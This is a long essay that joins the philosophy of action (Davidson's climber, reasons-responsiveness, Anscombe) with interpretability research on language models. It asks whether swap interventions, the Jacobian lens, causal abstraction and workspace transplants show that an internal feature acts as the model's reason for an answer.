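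A disposition has characteristic manifestations, but it can also have side effects. Suppose a man carrying a vase worries so much about its fragility that he stumbles. The vase's fragility helped cause the stumble, but stumbling is not a manifestation of fragility. Similarly, a desire to be rid of a weight is a disposition to do what one thinks will get rid of it. When the climber's desire makes him so nervous that his hold loosens, the loosening is a side effect of the desire.

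This seems right about the climber, but "manifestation" now needs explaining as much as "in the right way" did. Hyman answers that this difficulty arises for dispositions in general, not just for theories of action. Critics reply that desires are not dispositions at all. Davidson had already noted one way a desire differs from a simple disposition such as solubility, which we can define by a single test. A desire also shows in feelings, and in actions that it does not rationalize.

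Evidence of what a climber would do in other circumstances can show that he wants to be rid of the weight, but not that he loosened his hold for that reason. A climber who let go for that reason would presumably have tied the rope to a rock if he could, or urged the other man to find a foothold. But Davidson's climber has the same desire, and before his nerve failed he would have taken the same opportunities.

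### Responsiveness to reasons

In their theory of moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask what the mechanism behind an action would have done if the agent had had different reasons. Suppose the climber learns that the rope is also tied to his own harness, so that letting go would kill them both. This news would have changed his mind if he had been deciding whether to let go, but if his hands were merely shaking, they might well have let go anyway.

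A mechanism meets the weakest standard of responsiveness if there is at least one possible situation in which the agent has a sufficient reason to act otherwise and does so through the same mechanism. But fright might meet that standard, because the news about the harness could make the climber clench his fists in terror. We could also require him to act otherwise for that reason, but then we would be using the notion we are trying to explain. A better standard would require the action to vary sensibly across many situations, though philosophers would still have to say how many, and what counts as the same mechanism.

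*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) holds that current reasoning models are already weakly reasons-responsive. This may well be correct, but it concerns a whole system. We could not infer from it whether "Texas" was the model's reason on a particular prompt, just as we could not infer why you poisoned Charles from the fact that you respond to reasons.

To find out why you poisoned Charles, we could ask whether you would still have done it if a doctor had cured his pain. If not, the wish to spare him pain probably mattered. If so, we learn less, because you might have acted from mercy while having another motive that would have been enough without it. Davidson discusses a similar possibility in considering free action: a man may do something intentionally, because of his own wants and beliefs, that other forces would have made him do anyway. For the same reason, if researchers removed "Texas"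 and the model still produced "Austin" through the shortcut from "Dallas", they would not have shown that "Texas" did nothing before they removed it.

### Must the agent recognise the reason?

Christine Korsgaard thinks that causal accounts leave out the agent. A man might be conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink and sees a pencil sharpener. His belief and desire would cause his action but would not make sense of it. Korsgaard says that conditioning him to use a drinks machine instead would not make him any more rational. To act rationally, he must himself recognise that a consideration is a reason, and this recognition must move him to act.

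In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser defends a milder view, on which an agent must take something as a reason but need not consciously deliberate. A man picks up an umbrella because of the thick clouds, and a woman jumps into a river to save a drowning child. Neither weighs pros and cons, but each seems to treat some consideration as favouring what they do. Schlosser distinguishes this kind of explanation from one in which mental states explain and rationalize an action even though the agent may see no reason for it. The climber's want and belief seem to provide only the second kind.

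Still, requiring recognition doesn't rule out every version of the climber case. The climber may recognise that the danger is a reason to let go, be horrified that he sees it that way, and lose his grip. His recognition caused him to lose his grip, but again in the wrong way.

Peter Railton and others have argued that requiring recognition also threatens an infinite regress. Jess goes to the hospital because her father is there. According to Korsgaard, she must recognise this as a reason. If that recognition simply happened to her, it was no more a response to reasons than the conditioning it was supposed to replace. If she came to it for a reason, she must have recognised that further reason as a reason, and so on, so she would need infinitely many recognitions before she could act.

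Korsgaard's later work suggests where the regress could stop. Some principles, such as taking the means to one's ends, are part of what it is to act, so nobody needs a further reason to follow them. But if following such a principle requires recognising that one's action accords with it, the regress continues. If it doesn't, a person can be guided by a principle without recognition, and it is unclear why she would need recognition to be guided by her father's illness. Lewis Carroll made a related point about logic with a tortoise who refuses to draw any conclusion until someone has written down a further premise permitting him to draw it.

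Arpaly and Schroeder apply the argument to deliberation. We deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. If we could act for a reason only by deliberating first, we would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on. So some processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary must let us think and act for reasons. Once we accept that such processes exist, we can see that they are everywhere and that deliberation is a tool that helps in difficult cases.

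This argument is convincing, and it answers an easy objection to the Dallas case, that Claude 3.5 Haiku had no reason for answering "Austin" because it wrote out no reasoning first. The argument does not rule out Schlosser's milder view, provided that taking something as a reason is not another act done for a reason. But if taking something as a reason is a disposition, we need to know when an action manifests that disposition, which is the same problem the climber example raises.

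### The non-causalist's reply

All these repairs assume that Davidson was right to look for a cause. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, points out that Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation. We have to distinguish the reasons a person merely has from those she acts on, and Davidson thought causation was the only way, or the best way, to do so. His argument would fail if there were a better way.

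Kietzmann draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's work to explain when a state causes an action as a reason. People normally know what they are doing intentionally, and why, without observing themselves or inferring it. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge. On this view, the reason for which someone acts is the one that figures in their practical knowledge. The climber learns by observation that his hand has opened, when he feels the rope slipping. He has no practical knowledge of letting go, so he did not do it for a reason.

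The case of Charles is harder, because you can be wrong about your own motives. Kietzmann therefore adds Georg Henrik von Wright's proposal that the reason must also be the one that best fits the person's character and life. If you have schemed for years to get Charles's money, mercy is an unlikely motive. Kietzmann argues that Davidson's own account of how we interpret other people appeals to this kind of fit and not to causes.

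Davidson could reply that a good fit is only evidence about which motive you acted on. When mercy and greed fit your life equally well, it seems there may still be a fact about which one moved you, and causation is the obvious candidate for what makes it true. But this reply falls short of the proof that many philosophers think Davidson gave. If Anscombe is right, the explanation the model can give for its answer may matter more than anything researchers learn by changing its features.

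### From the climber to the feature

We can restate the repairs as requirements on "Texas", and each gives a reason to run one of the five tests.

If "Texas" acts through its content, replacing that content should produce an output that the new content supports. In the Dallas experiment, swapping in five different places produced five different and fitting answers. Thoughts of different ways to harm someone, by contrast, would all have had the same effect on the climber's hands. This difference is a good reason to swap features rather than only remove them. But swapping doesn't rule out a fluke as specific as the climber's fear of ropes, and the telephone exchange would also pass this test.

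The test of combination comes from Davidson's criticism of Paul Churchland. Churchland proposed a law that people do whatever they believe is the best way to get what they want, if they know how, are able to, and have no overriding want. Davidson objected that someone might satisfy all these conditions and still fail to put the want and the belief together. A network might likewise contain "Texas" and "capital" without combining them, so finding both active isn't enough to show that the network combines them.

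One way to apply the dispositional repair is to test the features on other tasks. If they carry the information that a place is in Texas, they should also help the model answer questions about the governor or the neighbouring states. As with the climber's desire, success would be better evidence of what kind of internal state this is than of what it did on one prompt.

A test of reasons-responsiveness changes the context around the feature. For example, the prompt might say that Texas has moved its capital to Houston, or ask for a deliberately wrong answer. If the "Texas" feature works as a consideration, it should no longer push the model towards "Austin" as it did before. One such result would be weak evidence, since even fright can change in response to the right information.

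We ask the model what the feature represents to test for recognition. Because of the regress, a failure to report "Texas" doesn't prove that the feature was only a causal step, since people too can act for reasons they have not thought about. A follower of Anscombe would give the model's answer more weight.

### Can a formula find the reasons?

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose a method that describes a network's individual units as reasons from the start. It needs only a record of how active each unit is on a sample of inputs, without separate training or interventions.

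The method starts with a finite set of situations, such as images paired with their correct labels. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true, so "the image shows a 3" is the set of pairs labelled 3. A unit's "reasons vector" is the list of its activations in all these situations. Hornischer and Leitgeb then treat the list as evidence. They multiply the prior probability of each situation by e raised to the unit's activation there, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The unit's strength as a reason for a proposition A depends on how far this changes the odds of A:

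strength = ½ log (odds of A after the update / odds of A before it)

Suppose there are four equally likely prompts, two of them about Texas. A unit's activation is 2 on those two and 0 on the others. The odds that the prompt is about Texas rise from 1 to e², so the unit's strength for that proposition is 1. It has a strength of −1 for the proposition that the prompt is not about Texas.

Hornischer and Leitgeb also intervened to test whether the strengths predict what units do. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, they altered the 20 units in one layer with the greatest strength for a chosen digit, trying to make the network classify images of other digits as that digit. They succeeded about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. They also had Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten of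 the 896 values in its last layer turned correct "positive" answers into "negative" ones in 97.9% of cases. A similar change in the other direction worked in 98.6%.

The strengths can help researchers find units that matter to the output, but the method doesn't distinguish reasons from mere causal steps. It gives every unit a strength, possibly zero or negative, for every proposition whose prior probability is neither 0 nor 1. If the two Texas prompts were also the only ones with an even number of words, the unit would have the same strength for "the prompt has an even number of words". A switch in the telephone exchange that closes when someone dials 512 would have a high strength for "the caller wants Austin".

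The formula measures how much a unit's activity should change an observer's beliefs. The researchers also choose the prior probabilities, usually giving every situation the same one, so these aren't the network's beliefs either. The activity can give an observer a reason to believe something without being the network's reason for anything, just as smoke from a chimney gives a passer-by a reason to think someone is home.

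If we treated every unit above some threshold of strength as a reason, we would count the digit network's answer as a reason for itself. Hornischer and Leitgeb found low strengths in the network's early layers and higher ones later on. In the output layer, the unit for each digit had a high strength for the proposition that the image shows that digit, but that unit's activity is the network's answer. The film-review experiment has a related weakness, since the researchers intervened in the last layer, where a unit that strongly favours "positive" may only be passing on a result computed in earlier layers.

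## Does the output change to match the content?

If Jess goes to the hospital because she believes her father is there, then changing where she believes he is should change where she goes. If we persuaded her that he had moved to a clinic across town, we would expect her to drive to the clinic. If the news only left her too confused to leave the house, we would learn that the old belief affected the trip, but not that she was acting on its content.

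In the swap test, researchers replace a feature whose content is c with one whose content is c′ and leave everything else alone. The feature passes if the output changes to the one that c′ supports given everything else, but not if the output is merely different or worse.

### What ablation misses

Let x be the prompt and F the feature. Write y(x | do(F = c′)) for the model's most likely answer when someone sets F to c′ from outside and lets the forward pass run on. (The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation.) Write a(c′, x) for the answer that c′ supports given the rest of the prompt. The model passes on this prompt if

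y(x | do(F = c′)) = a(c′, x)

Over N pairs of a prompt and a replacement content, the result is a rate:

success rate = (number of pairs that satisfy the equation) / N

A pair is informative only if c and c′ support different answers. Replacing "spider" with "scorpion" in a question about legs would be uninformative, because both have eight. Success is also stronger evidence when there are many plausible answers. A swap that only disrupted the model's processing would still produce "6" fairly often in a question about legs, but it would rarely produce the correct capital city. Researchers usually fill in a(c′, x) from general knowledge, which assumes that the model has the same knowledge. If the model doesn't know how many legs a woodlouse has, a swap to "woodlouse" will fail however the model uses the feature. A high success rate is therefore better evidence for the use of content than a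 low one is against it.

Ablation can't replace this test. Suppose, for example, that two small networks say how many legs a web-spinning animal has by choosing between 4, 6 and 8. Each network scores every answer and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. In network A, an active "spider" feature adds 3 to the score of 8, and an active "ant" feature adds 3 to the score of 6. In network B, the words "spins webs" select the answer 8 directly, and any active animal feature adds 3 to the selected answer's score, so the animal features affect how strongly B favors an answer but not which answer it favors.

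With "spider" active, both networks give 8 a probability of e³ / (e³ + 1 + 1), or 91%. With no animal feature active, all the scores are zero.

| | Normal run | "Spider" removed | "Spider" replaced with "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 8 (91%) | 4, 6 and 8 (33% each) | 6 (91%) |
| Network B | 8 (91%) | 4, 6 and 8 (33% each) | 8 (91%) |

An experimenter who only removed features would see the same drop in both networks and might conclude that both work out the number of legs from the animal. The two networks would still give identical results if the ablation were repeated on a thousand prompts, but the swap distinguishes them immediately.

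### The Jacobian lens

To run the test on a real model, researchers need the feature and its replacement in the same format. In the Dallas experiment, they trained a second network and grouped its features by hand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which yields one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The method is based on which words the model would become more likely to produce, now or later in the text, if the activity at some point in the network shifted slightly.

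Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t. A small change there spreads through the remaining layers and alters the residual stream at the final layer, both at t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian is the table of rates that describes this, with one entry for the effect of each number in the earlier list on each number in the final one. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and take the average:

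J_ℓ = average over passages, t and t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

The averaging matters because, on any one prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular way the concept is used in that prompt. In a question about legs, a nudge towards "spider" makes "8" more likely. In a story about an old house, it may make "web" more likely, and in another passage "spider" itself. Averaging over unrelated passages is meant to keep the general tendency and remove the effects specific to each prompt.

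To read the activity at a given point, the researchers multiply it by the averaged Jacobian and then apply the model's own last step, in which a matrix W_U turns the final residual stream into a score for each token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" rescales the list and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranking of words. In roughly the first third of the network, this ranking is mostly noise, and in the last few layers it becomes a prediction of the next token. In the layers between, it often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

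*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, shows the effect in a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". The word "spiders" tops the list at layers 22 to 24 of 34, and at layer 25 the list shifts towards "legs" and "claws". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out the Jacobian and applies W_U directly, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the last one. With that method, "spider" appears only after layer 26 on the same prompt.

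Each token also has its own direction, the corresponding row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so enough of these directions could combine to form almost any pattern of activity. But only a few are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of patterns formed by adding a small number of token directions, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. At any point, the J-space part accounts for at most a tenth of the activity's variance. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some theories of consciousness describe, but the swap test doesn't depend on that comparison.

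The lens also gives them a way to swap concepts. Let v_s be the direction for the source concept and v_t the direction for the target, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Then

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two numbers in c are the amounts of each direction in the activity, and σ swaps them. The pseudoinverse of V, written V⁺, is needed because the two directions usually overlap. In the simple case where they are perpendicular and have length 1, if h is (5, 1, 3), with the numbers standing for "spider", "ant" and everything else, the swap changes it to (1, 5, 3). The researchers make this swap at every token position, over a range of layers, and let the model finish.

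### Spiders and ants

Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal representation, it answered 6.

In another of their examples, the model completes a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens shows that the model has already picked "fight" to end the next line, which it finishes with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, which shows that the planned ending was helping to choose the words leading up to it. In another example, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", and swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the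 Chinese word for "long".

Striking examples are easy to select, so the success rate matters more. Gurnee and colleagues took 50 two-hop questions and replaced the true intermediate step with one chosen at random from the same category. They counted a success only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random damage to the computation would be unlikely to produce the fitting answer so often.

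Some of the swaps may have failed because the lens has directions only for single tokens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian", and swapping the directions for the opening fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" doesn't change that. The researchers then built directions for whole words, using passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it. Swapping these directions changed the answer to "German". Over 112 pairs, swaps with the original lens succeeded much less often when a concept needed several tokens, while the whole-word directions worked about equally well at every length. A failed swap along a single-token direction therefore doesn't show that the content had no effect on the output.

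The study also found that ablating the lens direction for the intermediate step changed the model's predictions about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the corresponding logit lens direction. KL divergence measures how much a probability distribution changes, but not whether it changes towards anything in particular, so networks A and B would have had the same score.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the content affects the output through the J-space in particular, or whether any activity that correlates with the concept would have the same effect. For 90 two-hop questions, they made a second representation of each intermediate step without using the lens. For "China", they averaged the model's activity over prompts that vary in how they hint at China and what they ask about it, then subtracted the average across all the intermediates. They split the result, which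 they call a probe, into a J-space part, with roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they repeated the swaps.

| What the researchers exchanged | Prompts on which the fitting answer came first |
|---|---|
| Lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry to the J-space blocked | 6% |

The remainder contains most of what an observer could use to tell that the model has China in mind, yet exchanging it usually fails to change the answer. In the last row, the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from a normal run, so that later layers could not write the new concept into the J-space. Most of the remainder's modest effect then disappeared, which suggests that it had been working through the J-space. But holding the coordinates fixed keeps "China" in the J-space as well as keeping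 "France" out, so the altered remainder conflicts with what is already there. The 6% shows that the J-space has more influence on the answer when the two conflict, but it is less clear how much the remainder could do on its own.

### Is the answer already inside the feature?

A less interesting possible explanation of the spider result is that the directions for animals and numbers overlap. Spiders and the number eight often occur together, so the direction for "spider" might point partly towards "8", and the direction for "ant" partly towards "6". If each animal's direction contains, say, 0.4 of the direction for its number of legs, then replacing "spider" with "ant" also removes some "8" and adds some "6". The output would change to match the content even if no later layer worked out the number of legs from the animal.

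Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a subtler version in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Suppose a model must name the capital of the country that makes champagne. "Champagne" might call up a general "Frenchness", and "capital" a general "is a capital city". Adding the two would give Paris, just as adding "Frenchness" and "is a country" would give France. The model would retrieve both features in parallel and add them, rather than going from France to Paris. Swapping "France" would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness.

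Gurnee and colleagues reply with an argument about timing. They swapped either the intermediates or the answers ("8" for "6") at various layers. If the intermediate swap worked only through part of the answer contained in the intermediate, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. At those earlier layers, swapping "8" for "6" has little effect, presumably because the model hasn't yet computed the answer.

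This is a good reply to both versions, and Nanda accepts it for Claude. If the features for France and Paris both mainly represented Frenchness, swapping either one should have worked about equally well in the middle layers. But the figure is a median, so some individual swaps may still have succeeded because they also brought in the answer.

The reply also assumes that a model settles the intermediate step before the answer, but *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that it doesn't always do so. The study covers two fairly small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B, on questions with up to four hops. To find out what the activity at a given point in the model encodes, the researchers copied it into an unrelated prompt and read what the model wrote next. In Llama3-8B, on two-hop questions, the intermediate entity first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the end of the question's subject, and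 the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable earlier, at layer 4.2, than the first intermediate entity, at layer 5.6.

The timing reply holds up fairly well against this, because it concerns two-hop questions and the study reports no inversion there. The reply also depends on when a change affects the output, whereas the study mostly measures when a word becomes readable, and a readable word may have no effect on the output. However, at the last token of Llama3-8B's two-hop questions, the answer became readable slightly before the intermediate entity did (layer 10.1 against 11.8). So an intermediate entity that is readable at the end of a question may have appeared too late to affect the answer there, even if it affected the answer at an earlier token.

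The steps in longer chains sometimes occur in logical order, but this isn't guaranteed. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Interventions that didn't use the lens showed that the same depths mattered for the computation.

### Two attempts on other models

Nanda and two junior colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 passages. They wrote new questions suited to the model's abilities and compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer.

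The experiments on translation and misspelled words worked, both when the team read concepts with the lens and when they intervened. The experiments on rhyme and arithmetic failed, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes by the experimenters or to a weaker model. On two-hop questions, swapping the answer worked better in every case than swapping the intermediate, which had at first seemed to have a weak but real effect. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris, which are related in the simple additive way described above.

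Nanda remains convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, partly because of the timing result, the rhymes and other examples. That is a reasonable view of the evidence as a whole, but on two-hop recall, Qwen doesn't show the pattern that was evidence against a hidden answer in Claude. This doesn't show that Qwen ignores the intermediate step, since swapping the answer should work well in any model once there is an answer to swap. But a successful two-hop swap is weak evidence until it is compared with an answer swap, and that comparison can give different results in different models.

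*Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, the study with the Canadian flag, also tried the swap along single directions in Qwen3-VL-8B. Exchanging the directions for "Canada" and "Australia" changed the model's answer to "which country?", but its answer about the capital stayed "Ottawa". This fails the swap test, because the change of country apparently didn't carry over to what follows from it.

The researchers then altered more of the activity. They described each country by a set of token directions, which for Canada included "Canadian" and "maple", and ran the model on the Australian flag with the same question. If P picks out the part of the activity that lies along the directions for both countries, the new activity is

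h′ = (I − P) h_Canada + P h_Australia

so everything outside those directions stays Canadian. The answer became "Canberra". Over the 50 flags in the study, five well-chosen directions per country redirected nearly all the answers about capitals. The researchers suggest that a concept spreads over more directions when it comes from a picture, since no word in the prompt anchors it.

That may be right, but the method strengthens the worry about hidden answers. The researchers took the Australian activity from a run in which the model was working out the capital of Australia, and they copied it at every layer of the language part of the network. In the later layers, that activity would have contained "Canberra". They left the names of capitals out of the chosen directions, which helps, but token directions overlap, so some of the answer could have been copied along with the country.

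They also tried deleting the original country's directions and adding an average direction for the new country. With larger sets of directions, this suppressed the original capital more thoroughly than the copying method did but produced the new capital less often. Ablation and swapping therefore gave different results in a real model, as they did in the toy networks.

### The general theory behind the test

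Philosophers and computer scientists have a general account of what such experiments test, which they call causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say when a physical system carries out a given computation. Start with a simple high-level model H of the computation, such as "description → animal → number of legs", and a detailed low-level model L of the network. Then find a mapping τ that translates states of the network into states of H, and a mapping ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

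τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

The equation holds when intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simple model. For example, putting "ant" into Claude and reading off the number of legs should give the same answer as writing "ant" in the middle box of the diagram. The success rate of the swap test estimates how often the equation holds for one box.

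Their main example is a task that psychologists set for children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The pairs match if the objects are the same within each pair, as with two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if they differ within each pair. A natural high-level model compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

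Geiger and colleagues, like Dretske, require that a representation carry information that the system uses, and that it be able to misrepresent. In the faces example, suppose both faces are smiling and we set the middle variable to "different". The variable now misrepresents the faces, which makes the final answer wrong. By these criteria, the swap in Claude made the model misrepresent a web-spinning animal as an ant, and that misrepresentation explains why it answered 6. This comes closer to explaining the output by content than an ablation could.

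Networks trained to compare pairs learned this computation, but researchers could not find it by matching groups of neurons to the variables. They found it only after rotating the space of activity, which means looking along new directions that combine the activity of many neurons. So the account has to allow some redescription of the network before the matching starts. Searching for suitable descriptions makes the test vulnerable in two ways.

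### Swaps that work by an unused route

Researchers often find the direction to swap by trial and error. They let a computer adjust it until swapping along it gives the outputs they want. A search of that kind rewards success by any route, including routes that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrated the danger in 2023, in a paper with the title *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

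A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose part of a network's activity consists of two numbers, (a, b). The number a is +1 for a spider and −1 for an ant, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read b, but b is 0 on every normal run. The network gets its answer from a separate number, r, which has the same values as a. It answers 8 if r + 3b is positive and 6 if r + 3b is negative.

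On a spider prompt, the activity is (1, 0) and r + 3b = 1, so the network answers 8. Suppose we replace the activity's component along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2 with its value from an ant prompt. That component is 1/√2 for the spider state and −1/√2 for the ant state, (−1, 0), so the swap moves the activity from (1, 0) to (0, −1). This sets b to −1, a value it never takes on a normal run. Since r is still 1, r + 3b = 1 − 3 = −2, and the network answers 6.

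The swap produces exactly the output that "ant" supports, even though neither a nor b helped produce the original 8. The direction works because it combines a number that tracks the animal but affects nothing with one that can affect the answer but is normally inactive. The experiment has therefore created a deviant causal chain, like the climber's.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in OpenAI's GPT-2 models, both in a task about who receives something in a short story and in recalling facts. They also described a case in which swapping along a direction worked properly, at a place in the network that earlier analysis had identified, and they didn't conclude that researchers should give up the method.

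In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and others argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that most people would find intuitive and want to keep. They thought the examples in GPT-2 came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about the word "illusion". A real network may spread one concept over parts that later layers use and parts that they ignore, so swapping both together need not be a mistake.

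The toy case is a false positive, however, if the question is what the network's reason was, and two checks would show this. The first is to swap along a and b separately. Swapping along a alone gives (−1, 0) and leaves the answer at 8, and swapping along b alone changes nothing because b is 0 for both animals. The second is to check whether the activity after the diagonal swap stays within the range of normal runs, and it does not.

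The Jacobian lens is less prone to this problem than a trained search, because Gurnee and colleagues computed its directions once, from general text, without regard to whether any swap would succeed. The readout also showed "spider" at the relevant places before anyone intervened, so its direction was not dormant. Some risk remains because the lens selects directions for their average effect on the model's words, and a direction can have that effect on most prompts without helping to produce the answer on this one. Stronger interventions add to the risk. The eightfold injections that some places needed in the Dallas experiment may well have pushed the activity beyond anything the model normally produces.

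### When the mapping does the work

The other weakness is that the result depends on how complicated a mapping we allow between network and content. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. If every mapping is allowed, we learn nothing about a network by saying that it implements a computation.

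A network with random connections that has never learned anything still produces different patterns of activity for different prompts. A flexible enough mapping can work like an enormous lookup table for those patterns. It can label as "spider" every pattern that arises from a prompt about web-spinning, and to swap in "ant", it can write in some pattern that happens to lead to the output 6. The swap succeeds, but the knowledge about spiders and ants is in the mapping, not the network. Sutter and colleagues trained similar mappings on real language model architectures with random, untrained connections, and the mappings scored 100% on the same kind of task about who receives something.

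The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, which can re-describe a space but can't hide a lookup table in it. Language-model researchers have nearly always made this restriction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had been found to have a non-linear form. But they also cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in "onion" representations, which encode a symbol's position in the size of a vector rather than its direction. A linear search would miss these. So the restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, which may not always be true. Sutter and colleagues argue that without the restriction, we have no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

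Geiger and colleagues consider allowing only interventions that are meaningful operations on things that already count as representations. This might suit a theory of computation, but it is of limited use here. If we must know which states are representations before running the swap test, a successful swap can't be evidence that "spider" is one.

They prefer to judge such questions by generalization and prediction, which seems the better approach. A lookup table made for spiders and ants gives us no reason to expect the right answer for beetles, but if a mapping is fixed in advance and then predicts the effect of swaps on new prompts with new contents, we have learned something about the network.

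The spider result does well by this standard because its mapping is linear and involves two directions at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues derived both directions from a thousand passages of ordinary text, without fitting them to questions about legs. The argument from triviality is a stronger objection to studies in which researchers train a flexible mapping until the swaps succeed, then cite that success as evidence that the network was using the content.

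## Is the content combined with other information or only passed on?

*PatchLens* (2026), a guide to interpretability methods for non-experts, describes a typical swap. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers then copy in activity from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied activity was enough to change it. But that activity may have represented either the Eiffel Tower, leaving later layers to work out the city, or Paris itself.

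A network may combine a feature's content with other information to compute a new answer, or the feature may only pass on an answer already computed elsewhere. A feature that only passes on an answer is the clearest case of something that is only a causal step, because "Paris" is not a reason to answer "Paris". An ordinary swap changes the output in both cases, and ablation damages it in both, so neither test distinguishes them.

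### A transplant with three possible answers

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) choose inputs that distinguish combining content with other information from only passing it on. A network has to answer "Where is the football?" One part of it, the source, has records of who holds what. Another part, the receiver, has records of where people are and gives the answer. In the recipient input, Jeff has the football in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor input, Bill has the football in the kitchen. The researchers run the network on the recipient input but replace the source's message with the one it sent on the donor input.

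| What the receiver does with the new message | Holder | Location records | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Jeff | Recipient's | Room |
| Relays the donor's answer | Bill | Donor's | Kitchen |
| Combines it with its own records | Bill | Recipient's | Hospital |

An ordinary donor would differ from the recipient only in who holds the football. Bill would be in the hospital in both inputs, so relay and recombination would both predict "hospital". He and Wu used only cases where all three answers differ, and selected them from the facts alone, before seeing any outputs.

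They first tried the method on four small networks whose design fixed where the computation happened. In two of them, the receiver received only the source's message, so the source had to compute the answer and send it. In the other two, the source sent information about the person, and the receiver looked that person up. All four networks answered every question correctly and depended on the message. The transplant gave the right verdict in all 4,096 cases, 1,024 for each network.

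### Four tests in order

The main experiments use AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters that He and Wu built for the purpose. It has four modules, two of which have records to read. For each token of the answer, the modules go through four rounds of reading and writing. After each round, a shared channel called the "workspace" sends a weighted mixture of their messages to all of them. The channel is named after global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes that use it. He and Wu trained the model only on final answers, so it had to learn what to put in the messages.

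They first switched the workspace off to check that the modules were using it. Four trained models had answered 98% of the two-step questions correctly. Without the workspace, their accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one set of records. The models now got 21–27% of the two-step questions right. The best possible guesser with only the receiver's records would have got about half right, so the models had come to depend on the workspace more than their design required.

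The three-answer transplant was meant to rule out the possibility that the content was only passed on. It produced the combined answer in 97% of 2,048 cases and the donor's answer in only 1%. Without a transplant, the combined answer appeared in 0.4%. Each message has a part made from the words in the records and a separate control part. Transplanting only the word part produced the combined answer in 1,741 cases, and transplanting only the control part produced it in 41, so the effect came mostly from the part that could carry Bill's name.

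The third test examines how the message changes the answer. The receiver finds records using queries, which are lists of numbers that it compares with each record. A new message could change the answer by changing the queries, or by affecting the receiver's state directly without changing the search. He and Wu kept the transplanted message but restored the original queries, and the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they instead kept the original message but installed the queries that the transplant had produced, the model gave the same answer as under the full transplant, again in 2,047 cases. The message therefore worked by redirecting the search from Jeff's record to Bill's. When they installed queries from a donor in which a third person, Cara, held the football, the model gave Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the change.

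Finally, they checked whether only one receiver could use the message. In a variant of the model, one source sends the same message to three receivers, which have records of people's locations, colours and access rights. A single transplanted message led all three to give their own combined answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without it.

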